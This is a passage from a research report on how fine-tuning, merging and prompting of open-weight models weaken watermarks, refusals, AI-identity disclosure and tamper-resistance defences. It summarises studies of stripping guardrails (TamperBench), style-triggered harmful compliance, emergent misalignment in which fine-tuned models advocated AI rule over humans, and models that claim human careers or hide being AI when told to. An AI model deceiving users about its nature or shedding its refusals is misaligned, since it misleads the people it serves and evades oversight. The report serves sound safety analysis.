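Compression hardly affects the watermarks, presumably because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. LoRA fine-tuning on maths had almost as little effect when the watermarks were tested on news text, but it weakened them considerably more on mathematical text. LoRA fine-tuning on web text cut detection of the trained-in green list to 52%. Watermarks fade fastest in the kind of text used for fine-tuning, which is usually the kind the customiser wants the model to produce.

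A watermark survives fine-tuning somewhat better when it is trained in on more tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the green list into a small GPT-2 model with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate was 63% instead of 47%, at a 1% false-positive rate. They doubt this is practical for large models, because it is expensive and the mark still fades under prolonged fine-tuning.

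Later designs try to make the watermark survive fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues adapt the watermark rule during training to what the model can learn, and train the mark to withstand the changes most likely to erase it. Their mark was detectable in 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best earlier methods in their comparison reached 48% and 23%. This is an improvement, but a modest amount of training still made the mark undetectable in most texts.

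*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of change. People often merge two models by averaging their weights, for example to combine a model that is good at German with one good at maths. Scharff and colleagues simulate this at every step of watermark training by mixing the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions, and they train until the mixture also carries the mark. With one common merging method, this raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average. Merging two fine-tuned models that had each lost much of the mark could even restore some of it.

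But in the same experiments, fine-tuning had already made the watermark much harder to detect before any merge. In Llama 3.1 8B, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects.

The most durable results come from Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*. They build a set of green lists into the model's final layer, which produces the token scores. The meaning of the preceding text determines which list gets the boost, so a paraphrase tends to trigger the same list as the original. This also avoids a weakness in the scheme of Christ and colleagues, where the favoured tokens never vary and an outsider could work out which they are. To detect the mark, the developer compares the marked model with the unmarked one:

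score = average over all tokens of log(p_marked / p_original)

If the marked model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the original gives it 0.2, that token adds 0.41 to the total before averaging. Text from the marked model contains more such tokens, so its average is higher.

Bakshi and colleagues detected nearly all watermarked news text from Llama 2 7B at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 91% after another model had paraphrased it. After they fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions and answers, detection stayed at 100% on news but fell to 70% on the model's replies to instructions. The older scheme of Christ and colleagues did equally well on those replies (71%), while detection was only 9% for a green-list watermark trained into the model. Longer fine-tuning on web text weakened every watermark they tested, including their own.

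OpenStamp has two practical limits. The original weights have to stay secret, because anyone with both versions could recover the mark by comparing them. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. The second limit is that a given score threshold has no fixed false-positive rate, because unmarked text from different sources typically scores differently. A threshold that works for news articles might wrongly flag more of some other kind of human writing.

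The percentages from these four projects can't be compared directly because the models, thresholds and amounts of fine-tuning differ. The most relevant test for impersonation would be fine-tuning on one person's letters or novels, but the main experiments used web text, maths, instructions and foreign-language data. Fine-tuning on a few hundred paragraphs might damage a watermark less than fine-tuning on millions of tokens of web text. But the watermarks faded most in the kinds of text the new examples covered, so a model trained to write like one person could lose its watermark mainly when writing like that person.

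### Fingerprints

A fingerprint, unlike a watermark in the text, is evidence about the weights, and can show which base model they descend from. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to get such evidence. In the first, the developer implants a signature before release, either as a pattern in the weights or as an unusual behaviour that only this model has. In the second, which they call heritage inference, researchers compare finished models without any advance preparation. Researchers have used it to reconstruct family trees of models from their weights alone, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

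A simplified calculation shows why a model's ancestry can remain detectable after customisation destroys its watermark. The correlation between two unrelated 4,096 × 4,096 random matrices is usually within 0.0005 of zero. If fine-tuning added an unrelated change as large as the original weights, the correlation between the old and new weights would still be about 0.71, and real fine-tuning usually changes them far less. Actual tests have to be more careful, because trained weights aren't simply random and someone might disguise them deliberately, but the weights still provide a lot of evidence.

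However, this kind of test needs the weights. It could help a developer show that a company has built a product on its model in breach of the licence, if the developer can obtain the company's version. A teacher checking an essay has only the text, and PhantomHunter often misidentified the model's family from text alone.

A text watermark doesn't reliably identify the model either. Gu and colleagues showed that a model can learn another model's watermark from its outputs, so someone could make damaging text appear to come from a competitor's model. They conclude that watermarks should be used only to detect machine-generated text, not to attribute it to a particular model. Gloaguen and colleagues worry less about this for open models, because anyone can already use the real model to produce harmful text with a genuine watermark. Neither kind of evidence identifies the person who ran the model.

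### Does a removable mark still label most text?

Supporters of watermarks can accept these results and still reply that most people never try to remove a mark. Someone who downloads a model to summarise reports will probably run it unchanged or in a compressed version, and both leave the mark almost intact. If unaltered copies produced 70% of an open model's text and fine-tuned copies produced the rest, a test that detected 98% of the unaltered copies' text and 25% of the fine-tuned copies' text would catch about 76% overall.

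The strength of this reply depends on the 70% figure, which is made up. Gloaguen and colleagues think altered copies are too common to ignore. They count almost 200,000 edited models on the download site Hugging Face, with over 200 million total downloads, and Scharff and colleagues estimate that the site has more than 40,000 merged models. Most people who made these copies presumably weren't trying to hide anything, and may have removed a mark without knowing it was there. But download counts don't measure how much text each copy produces, and some of the edits may be compression, which doesn't harm the mark. If half the text came from fine-tuned copies, the test would catch about 62%.

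Some customisers might be willing to restore the watermark. *WAPITI* (2024) proposes a way to transfer a watermark from a base model to its fine-tuned versions while keeping their new abilities. A company required to label its output by law or its own policy could use such a method. It would do little to stop someone who wants to pass the text off as their own, and that person could also choose a model that never had a watermark.

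Watermarks work best at labelling text from ordinary use, which commercial detectors already handle well. For that text, a watermark could add protection against false accusations. In the earlier university example, the detector wrongly flagged 95 essays, whereas a green-list test with a threshold of z = 4 should wrongly flag fewer than one. So far, it is mainly watermarks added by the generating program that offer this advantage. The durability results for watermarks in the weights are based on false-positive rates of 1% or 5%, and a stricter threshold would further lower the detection rates for altered models.

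## Which other safeguards depend on default behaviour?

Detectors and watermarks help people identify machine text after it is written. Other safeguards shape what the model writes in the first place, and developers train them in along with the assistant's tone. Four of these defaults matter most for customisation: a released assistant normally refuses to help with serious harm, discloses that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks, declines to pose as a real person in order to deceive, and hedges professional advice, for example by telling the user to see a doctor.

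These defaults come with the weights, so anyone who downloads a model and changes nothing gets them. This is an advantage over external filters, which a holder can leave out. But trained defaults can be changed, just as a model's writing style can. A sentence in the system prompt can be enough to override some defaults. Others usually take further training to change, and that training may have been done for a different purpose.

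### How thin a refusal can be

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was harmful. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

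To find out how much these stock openings matter, the researchers tested the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models learn from pretraining that in ordinary writing, a person who starts by declining rarely goes on to help. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect just by making a refusal the likely opening.

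The released chat models seem to use this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model on a set of harmful answers, measuring how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed at each position (the KL divergence). The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

A simple product shows the effect on a whole reply:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

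Suppose a base model gives these two factors the values 0.7 and 0.9, so that 63% of its replies are harmful. Safety training that cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged lowers the harmful rate to 0.09%, and the model looks very safe in a test. But anything that later raises the first factor to 0.2 brings the harmful rate back up to 18%. These numbers are invented, but the second factor does stay high in practice. When a reply already began with part of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model completed it harmfully in more than half of cases, compared with almost none under normal conditions.

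Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training material. People who write example conversations have no reason to write an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reward training, the model is scored on its own replies. Once these nearly always open with a refusal, the model hardly ever produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

The models in these experiments are old and small, and two later papers qualify the results. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful replies increasingly clearly as the reply gets longer, when read at special marker tokens inserted into the text. So the information needed for a late refusal seems to be present, even if the model makes little use of it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged safety training with a standard version on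 three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly on average. The standard version also had some effect there, so "a few tokens deep" describes most of the protection but not all of it, and better training can extend it.

### Losing refusals by accident

If a refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens, training that has nothing to do with safety could weaken it. A 2023 paper by Qi and others reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can do this. The table gives results from the 2024 paper for three ordinary tasks, showing how often two chat models gave harmful replies before and after fine-tuning.

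| Fine-tuned on | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (as released) | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The Llama model lost a good part of its refusals on two of the tasks, while Gemma barely changed on any of them. Training can therefore weaken refusals by accident, but whether it does depends on both the model and the data. The loss is also easy to miss, because somebody checking only whether the training had worked would have seen Llama's score on the database task rise from 14.9 to 99.1.

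The likely reason is that harmless examples are almost all requests followed by direct answers, so training on them makes the model more likely to open any reply with a direct answer. Qi and colleagues tested the role of the opening by repeating the training with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens of the reply. After training on the summarising task, Llama's rate of harmful replies was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and the penalty caused almost no loss of skill at the task.

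Training for a style carries a more specific risk. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) uses "style" to mean the form a request asks for, such as a list or a poem. The researchers first took 2,134 harmful requests from seven standard tests and made a second version of each without the style words, so that "create a list of" followed by a dangerous topic became just the topic. Of 36 chat models, 32 gave harmful replies more often to the full requests than to the bare topics.

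That comparison is a little unfair because a bare noun phrase isn't clearly a request, and a model could reasonably respond with a definition. But the researchers report that the effect persisted in a separate experiment with style phrases they had added themselves, and their fine-tuning experiment doesn't depend on the comparison with bare topics.

For that experiment, the researchers prepared several versions of 1,000 harmless instructions: one asking for lists, one asking for poems, one with the original mixture of styles, and one with the style words removed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version, then gave each model the harmful requests in the same styles. Harmful replies rose sharply when the style of the request matched the style of the training data, so a model trained on harmless lists became more likely to write harmful lists. The effect grew with the share of training examples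 in that style. Moving the style words from the beginning of the request to the end made little difference.

Xiao and colleagues think that a model trained on many harmless requests in one style learns to treat that style as a sign that a request is harmless. Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds a small number of harmful requests with refusals to the training data, in the same mix of styles as the rest. They compared it with five other defences on three models. The models learned the new style about equally well with every method, but only SafeStyle fully preserved the models' refusals of harmful requests.

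These experiments don't cover imitation of an individual's voice, which is very different from a list format, but the same mechanism could easily apply. Someone who fine-tunes a model on their own letters is likely to build a training set in which every request asks for a letter in that person's style and the model always complies. It would be easy to test whether this weakens refusals for harmful letters in particular. SafeStyle would take such a user little effort, but only a user who wants to keep the refusals has a reason to adopt it.

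Removing refusals on purpose is more reliable than losing them by accident. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from all 21 open-weight models they tested while largely preserving the models' abilities. Journalists used free software to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report from May republished by The Irish Times. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. Google, whose Gemma models were also part of the investigation, called the technique a known challenge for all open models.

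### Broad changes from narrow training

The damage described so far is to a model's refusals, with its other behaviour left much the same. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should rule over humans, even when the questions were unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. An open-weight model from Alibaba showed a weaker effect.

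The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it. The model may have learned something about the kind of character who would secretly sabotage a user's work, and then behaved like that character elsewhere. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect by training on other narrow material, such as bad medical advice, in open-weight models with as few as half a billion weights.

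A model trained to imitate a persona may learn its character as well as its style. A model tuned on the posts of an abusive or dishonest writer could therefore behave worse in general. But the experiments used material in which the assistant consistently harms or misleads the user. Most people's letters and blog posts contain nothing like that, so there is little reason to expect the same effect from imitating them.

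### Admitting to being an AI

A model's readiness to say that it is an AI is much easier to change than its refusals, because this default can lapse without any training. The most detailed evidence on open-weight models comes from Diep's audit, *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025, revised September 2026). Diep gave sixteen models a one-sentence system prompt that assigned a human profession, such as "a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience". For comparison, Diep also tested two neutral conditions, an empty prompt and a prompt describing an AI assistant.

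In each conversation, the model was then asked the same four questions: how it had acquired its knowledge and expertise, where its ability to reason came from, what the limits of its knowledge were, and how it could know that its explanations of itself were accurate. Fifty conversations for each combination of model and prompt produced 19,200 answers. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each answer disclosed that an AI was speaking. Even a passing reference to training data counted as disclosure if the rest of the answer stayed in character. Diep labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with the original version of this judge on 95.5% of them.

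| Role in the system prompt | Disclosed in first answer | Disclosed, all four answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% |
| AI assistant | 100% | 99.9% |
| Financial adviser | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

The models almost always explained that they had learned from data when they were given no profession, but often described a career when they were given one. Llama 4 Scout, as the neurosurgeon, recounted medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. The average over the four professions was 36.2% for all answers and about 10% for the first answer, which is more relevant for a user who accepts the first answer and doesn't ask again.

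The differences between professions are harder to interpret because Diep tried only one wording for each. The neurosurgeon's prompt claims much more personal distinction than the financial adviser's, which only mentions having helped hundreds of clients, so the models' answers may reflect these claims of distinction as much as the profession.

The models differed even more. In a separate run with the neurosurgeon's prompt, Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." The last two columns show disclosure without and with that sentence.

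| Model | Weights (billions) | Four professions | Neurosurgeon | Neurosurgeon, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 74.2% | 55.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 235 | 73.0% | 53.5% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 70.4% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 64.6% | 64.5% | 79.5% |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 61.4% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 | 55.7% | 34.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 34.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
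| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 32.7% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 235 | 24.4% | 9.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 20.1% | 7.5% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 17.6% | 5.5% | 88.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 15.1% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 15.0% | 13.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | 13.6% | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 69.5% |

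Model size explains very little of the variation in disclosure rates. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the same size, but V3 disclosed four times as often. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B also disclosed far less than the non-reasoning version. But the two gpt-oss models are also reasoning models and have some of the highest disclosure rates, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

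On average, the added sentence raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was roleplaying lowered it to 12.4%. Most of the models evidently could acknowledge being an AI while keeping the role, but didn't unless the prompt addressed the point directly. A clinic running an open model could therefore fix much of the problem with one line, although that line had no effect on Gemma and seems to have made Llama 4 Scout disclose slightly less often. None of the original prompts told the models to hide anything, so a holder can get a convincing human biography without asking for deception and possibly without intending it.

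Diep never directly asked whether the speaker was an AI, and staying in role when asked about one's expertise is a milder failure than denying being an AI. For the benchmark *RealityTest* (2026), UK government researchers asked more than 750 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a machine. They then put the direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models disclosed that they were AIs between 8% and 92% of the time. GPT-4o did so 13% of the time and the newer GPT-5.1 86%, so developers can evidently make this default much stronger.

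Developers can't yet ensure that a model will disclose that it is an AI when the person writing the system prompt doesn't want it to. In one study, adding a single sentence telling the six best text and speech models not to reveal that they were AI reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role or instruction to under 5%. Claude is a closed model, so the weakness isn't limited to open-weight models, though Anthropic could at least close the account of a customer it caught using such an instruction.

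Models also disclosed that they were AI less often in scenarios involving deception, such as scams, than in customer service, even when the prompt said nothing about disclosure. These are the scenarios where people most need to know. Only 31% of people's responses were direct questions. Many people asked something personal or requested a video call, and on dating sites they were especially reluctant to ask directly, probably because the question would insult a real match. Even if a model answered every direct question truthfully, most of these people would still have to work out for themselves whether they were talking to an AI.

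### Real people and professional advice

Researchers have done much less to measure the default against posing as a real person. This safeguard applies when a model claims to be that person to somebody who might believe it. It's easy to confuse this with writing in the style of a named author, which is a normal request that the models in the literary imitation study carried out.

Diep's results give a reason to doubt that the default would hold up well. Models that describe an invented surgical residency under a one-line prompt have already adopted a human identity, and a real name would be one more detail. But developers may have trained models specifically not to impersonate real people, particularly famous ones, in which case a name could trigger a refusal that an anonymous profession doesn't. That training could hardly protect a private individual whose name the model doesn't recognise,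 because the model couldn't tell a real neighbour from a fictional character.

Hedging in professional advice has been declining even in models that nobody has customised. Diep cites a 2025 study by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou that found medical disclaimers becoming less common with successive generations of models. The decline may be partly deliberate, since users complain about boilerplate warnings and a disclaimer on every answer soon stops being informative. A holder who wants confident medical advice therefore has less hedging to remove than before.

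A model can also express uncertainty without disclosing the more important fact that it is a program. In the conversation with Llama 4 Scout, the supposed neurosurgeon admitted to uncertainty and to the limits of clinical knowledge, as a careful doctor would, but never mentioned being a program. Diep points out that a reader alert to overconfidence would find nothing wrong with it. Even an explicit warning may not help much. In a 2024 experiment that Diep cites, telling people beforehand that a chatbot might be inaccurate did not reduce their trust in it when it wrote in an authoritative style.

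## Can weights be made to resist unwanted customisation?

Refusals and other trained defaults are easy to undo, partly because developers add them late, on top of abilities the model already has. Several research groups have therefore tried to build resistance into the weights before release. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo a safeguard by altering the weights. Researchers usually measure it in training steps, each of which updates the weights once using a small batch of examples.

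Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make harmful changes onerous. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* cites a formal version of this idea, in which the conditions for an effective defence depend on the attacker's training budget. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

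### How the defences are meant to work

One approach is to rehearse the attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, describe a family of methods in which the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on an unwanted task, as an attacker might, and then adjusts the original so that the same attack works less well. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

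L_keep(θ) − λ × L_harm(A(θ))

Here L_keep is the model's error on the tasks it should still do, A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack, and L_harm is the error of those altered weights on the unwanted task. The minus sign means the developer wants the attacker's error to be high, and λ sets how much that matters compared with ordinary usefulness. The model should also remain easy to fine-tune for everything else, or there would be little point in releasing its weights. Whether this "immunisation" works in practice depends on how closely real attacks resemble the simulated attack A the developer chose.

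Unlearning tries to remove an unwanted ability that a model has already acquired. In circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, the developer trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to shift it at right angles to its earlier direction on harmful text. The shift is meant to disrupt whatever the model would otherwise have done with the harmful text. The ability may still remain in the weights in a form that a little further training can revive.

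The third approach is to leave the material out of pretraining, so that an attacker has nothing to revive and must teach the model the subject from scratch. The developer has to decide what to exclude before training starts. Casper and colleagues point out that a faulty filter may only become apparent at the end of a long training run, and correcting it can mean retraining the whole model.

### Refusals under systematic attack

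Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands harmful fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to replace these incompatible tests with a common one.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. Of the nine kinds of tampering, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one disturbed its internal activity while it ran. For each combination of model and attack, they searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more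 than a tenth.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search can select a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to help anyone. One altered version of Qwen3 8B looked very harmful, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Harmfulness scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect how far the replies comply and how specific and convincing they are. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended Llama 3 8B assistant reached 0.88. TAR, a defence that rehearses attacks during training, lowered that by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to about 0.18 before any attack. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Greater size doesn't seem to help, since in a few tests on larger models, one form of harmful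 fine-tuning brought a 32-billion-weight model to 0.86 and a 70-billion-weight model to 0.93.

The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples in the data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, though it achieved much less on a Llama model. A careless user whose training data contains a few bad examples might do about as much damage as this attack, so such a defence could be worth having against accidents even though it fails against determined attackers.

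Few developers publish comparable tests of their own models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported on harmful fine-tuning before releasing it.

### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

TamperBench concerns models that have learned an answer but refuse to give it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned the answer is harder to misuse. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full collection and the others on versions with much of the material related to biological weapons removed. As a stand-in for dangerous information, they used published biology related to the subject but fairly harmless in itself.

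A language model extracted the filter's key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strong version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a final phase that used more specialised text. A weaker version used the same filter in the main part, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier, which kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same number of tokens, so removing documents did not reduce the total amount of training text.

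O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right on the standard version, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. The researchers observed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

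They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the excluded subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not add the missing knowledge to the filtered models, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Filtering therefore has an advantage over trained refusals, which a well-meaning user can damage without noticing.

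A defence that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning might not stop a determined attacker. The researchers' own attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they concede that running a few thousand more steps would cost little. They expect attackers to have more trouble obtaining good training data. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would probably require rarer expertise. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on this research, Casper (2025) called the result a proof of concept.

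The clearest limit of filtering is that anyone who has the weights can put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when they were given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. Casper and colleagues are less sure this settles the matter, because human experts are better than laypeople at searching for technical answers, and nobody has directly tested whether a model that lacks the relevant knowledge is also worse at searching.

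The experiment was also narrow. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and were never turned into assistants, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from doing laboratory work. An attempt to go further by training the models on false biology failed and often raised their scores. Casper and colleagues report that a filtering experiment with gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that the details of the filter matter. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can separate abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending computer systems.

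### The same answers at a different speed

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more fundamental challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They questioned whether missing knowledge was the reason the filtered models had learned more slowly. Their argument relies on the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers.

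A model with two weights shows how. Suppose it multiplies its input x by both of them:

y = a × b × x

A model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, gives the same answers with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But ordinary training changes a by an amount proportional to b, and b by an amount proportional to a. For a small step, the product ab therefore changes in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second version learns about 50 times as fast. Language models contain pairs of weight matrices that can be rescaled in the same way, without data or training.

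Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way and fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates. The table shows the median number of updates, over three runs, that each model took to reach 60% accuracy on its training material, and its average accuracy at the end.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% | Final accuracy, training material | Final accuracy, unseen material |
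|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against *Deep Ignorance*. The model in that row was trained on all the biology that the filter removed from the others, yet it reached 60% later than the filtered model, and its final score on unseen material was slightly lower. Slow learning in a test like this can therefore come from how the weights are scaled, and doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge.

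Rosati and colleagues also show that no measure of the information in a model can by itself guarantee slow recovery. Suppose the input x is always 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model answers ax. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, every answer is 0, so the answers contain no information about the correct ones. But the error is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

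The experiment doesn't establish the stronger claim in their introduction, that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artifact of how the weights represent the model. On unseen material, rescaling closed 8.7 of the 14.7 percentage points between the filtered and unfiltered models, and with three runs it is hard to know whether the remaining gap is real. The experiment also compares a filtered model that has been sped up with an unfiltered one left as released. An attacker could try to speed up either, so it would be fairer to compare the fastest version of each. The experiment also used 293 updates, far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original claim of resistance.

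Rescaling doesn't change a model's answers either, so a filtered model still lacks the facts until someone trains it on them. The finding that harmless fine-tuning doesn't restore those facts also stands. But slow learning under one standard attack no longer shows that filtering would hold against others. Rosati and colleagues' discussion is closer to this reading, since they describe their result as a limit on certification and accept that filtering and unlearning may still be useful.

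### Why style is harder to leave out

Even on the most favourable reading of *Deep Ignorance*, its method suits a body of facts much better than a way of writing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. The structure of a particular virus is knowledge of this kind, but evidence of how a tired parent, a sarcastic teenager or a retired engineer writes is spread across blogs, forums, interviews, novels and reviews. A filter strict enough to remove that evidence would have to discard most informal writing, and the resulting model would presumably also be worse at understanding its users.

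The closest experimental evidence concerns toxicity, which is partly a matter of style. Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one of these models and found that the filtered model was not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. A series of examples in the prompt could also bring out such behaviour. They speculate that this is because a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. The same may be true of a preference for short sentences or semicolons, though none of these experiments tested style in general.

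The pretraining data may contain nothing to filter for an ordinary person's style, because the model has to learn it from samples that the imitator provides. Pasting someone's letters into a prompt is like letting a filtered model read the relevant abstract, which is where filtering failed. Fine-tuning on the letters also avoids the expected shortage of data, since an impostor can often copy a target's posts for free, whereas data on dangerous biology may be expensive to collect.

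Biology has legitimate uses too, and a vaccine researcher may want the same papers as an attacker. Developers can still decide to leave those papers out of the training data because few users lose anything. Most people never ask a model about advanced virology, and a specialist who does can supply the papers. But almost everyone who uses a model for writing wants some control over its style, so a developer can't remove that control without making the model worse for one of its main uses.

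Training works the same way whether its purpose is good or bad. If a novelist fine-tunes a model on her own letters to help her draft a memoir, and an impostor who has obtained the same letters fine-tunes another copy in the same way, they end up with the same model, apart from random variation. Nothing in the weights or the examples shows whether she consented or what he will do with the results, so the model will imitate her equally well for either of them. A company training a model on its staff's letters to customers is in the same position as the novelist. Immunisation is meant to block a harmful task while leaving harmless ones open, which it can't do here because the harmful and harmless tasks are the same.

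### Blocking the imitation of named people

The argument is weaker for famous authors, since a developer can list them. The simplest measure is to train the model to refuse requests for their style, but these refusals would have all the weaknesses that TamperBench found. A developer could also leave an author's works out of pretraining or try to make the model unlearn them. Someone with the weights who typed only the author's name would then get a poorer imitation, which would help against casual use.

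Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tested unlearning on a small scale. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on about 500 passages by eleven Dutch writers from before 1900, translated into modern Dutch or English. They then tried to make it forget about 130 of these passages, including everything by some of the writers. Another language model scored how closely the Llama model's writing resembled the originals in features such as style, narrative voice, character and plot. Fine-tuning increased the resemblance, and unlearning then reduced it substantially but left detectable traces.

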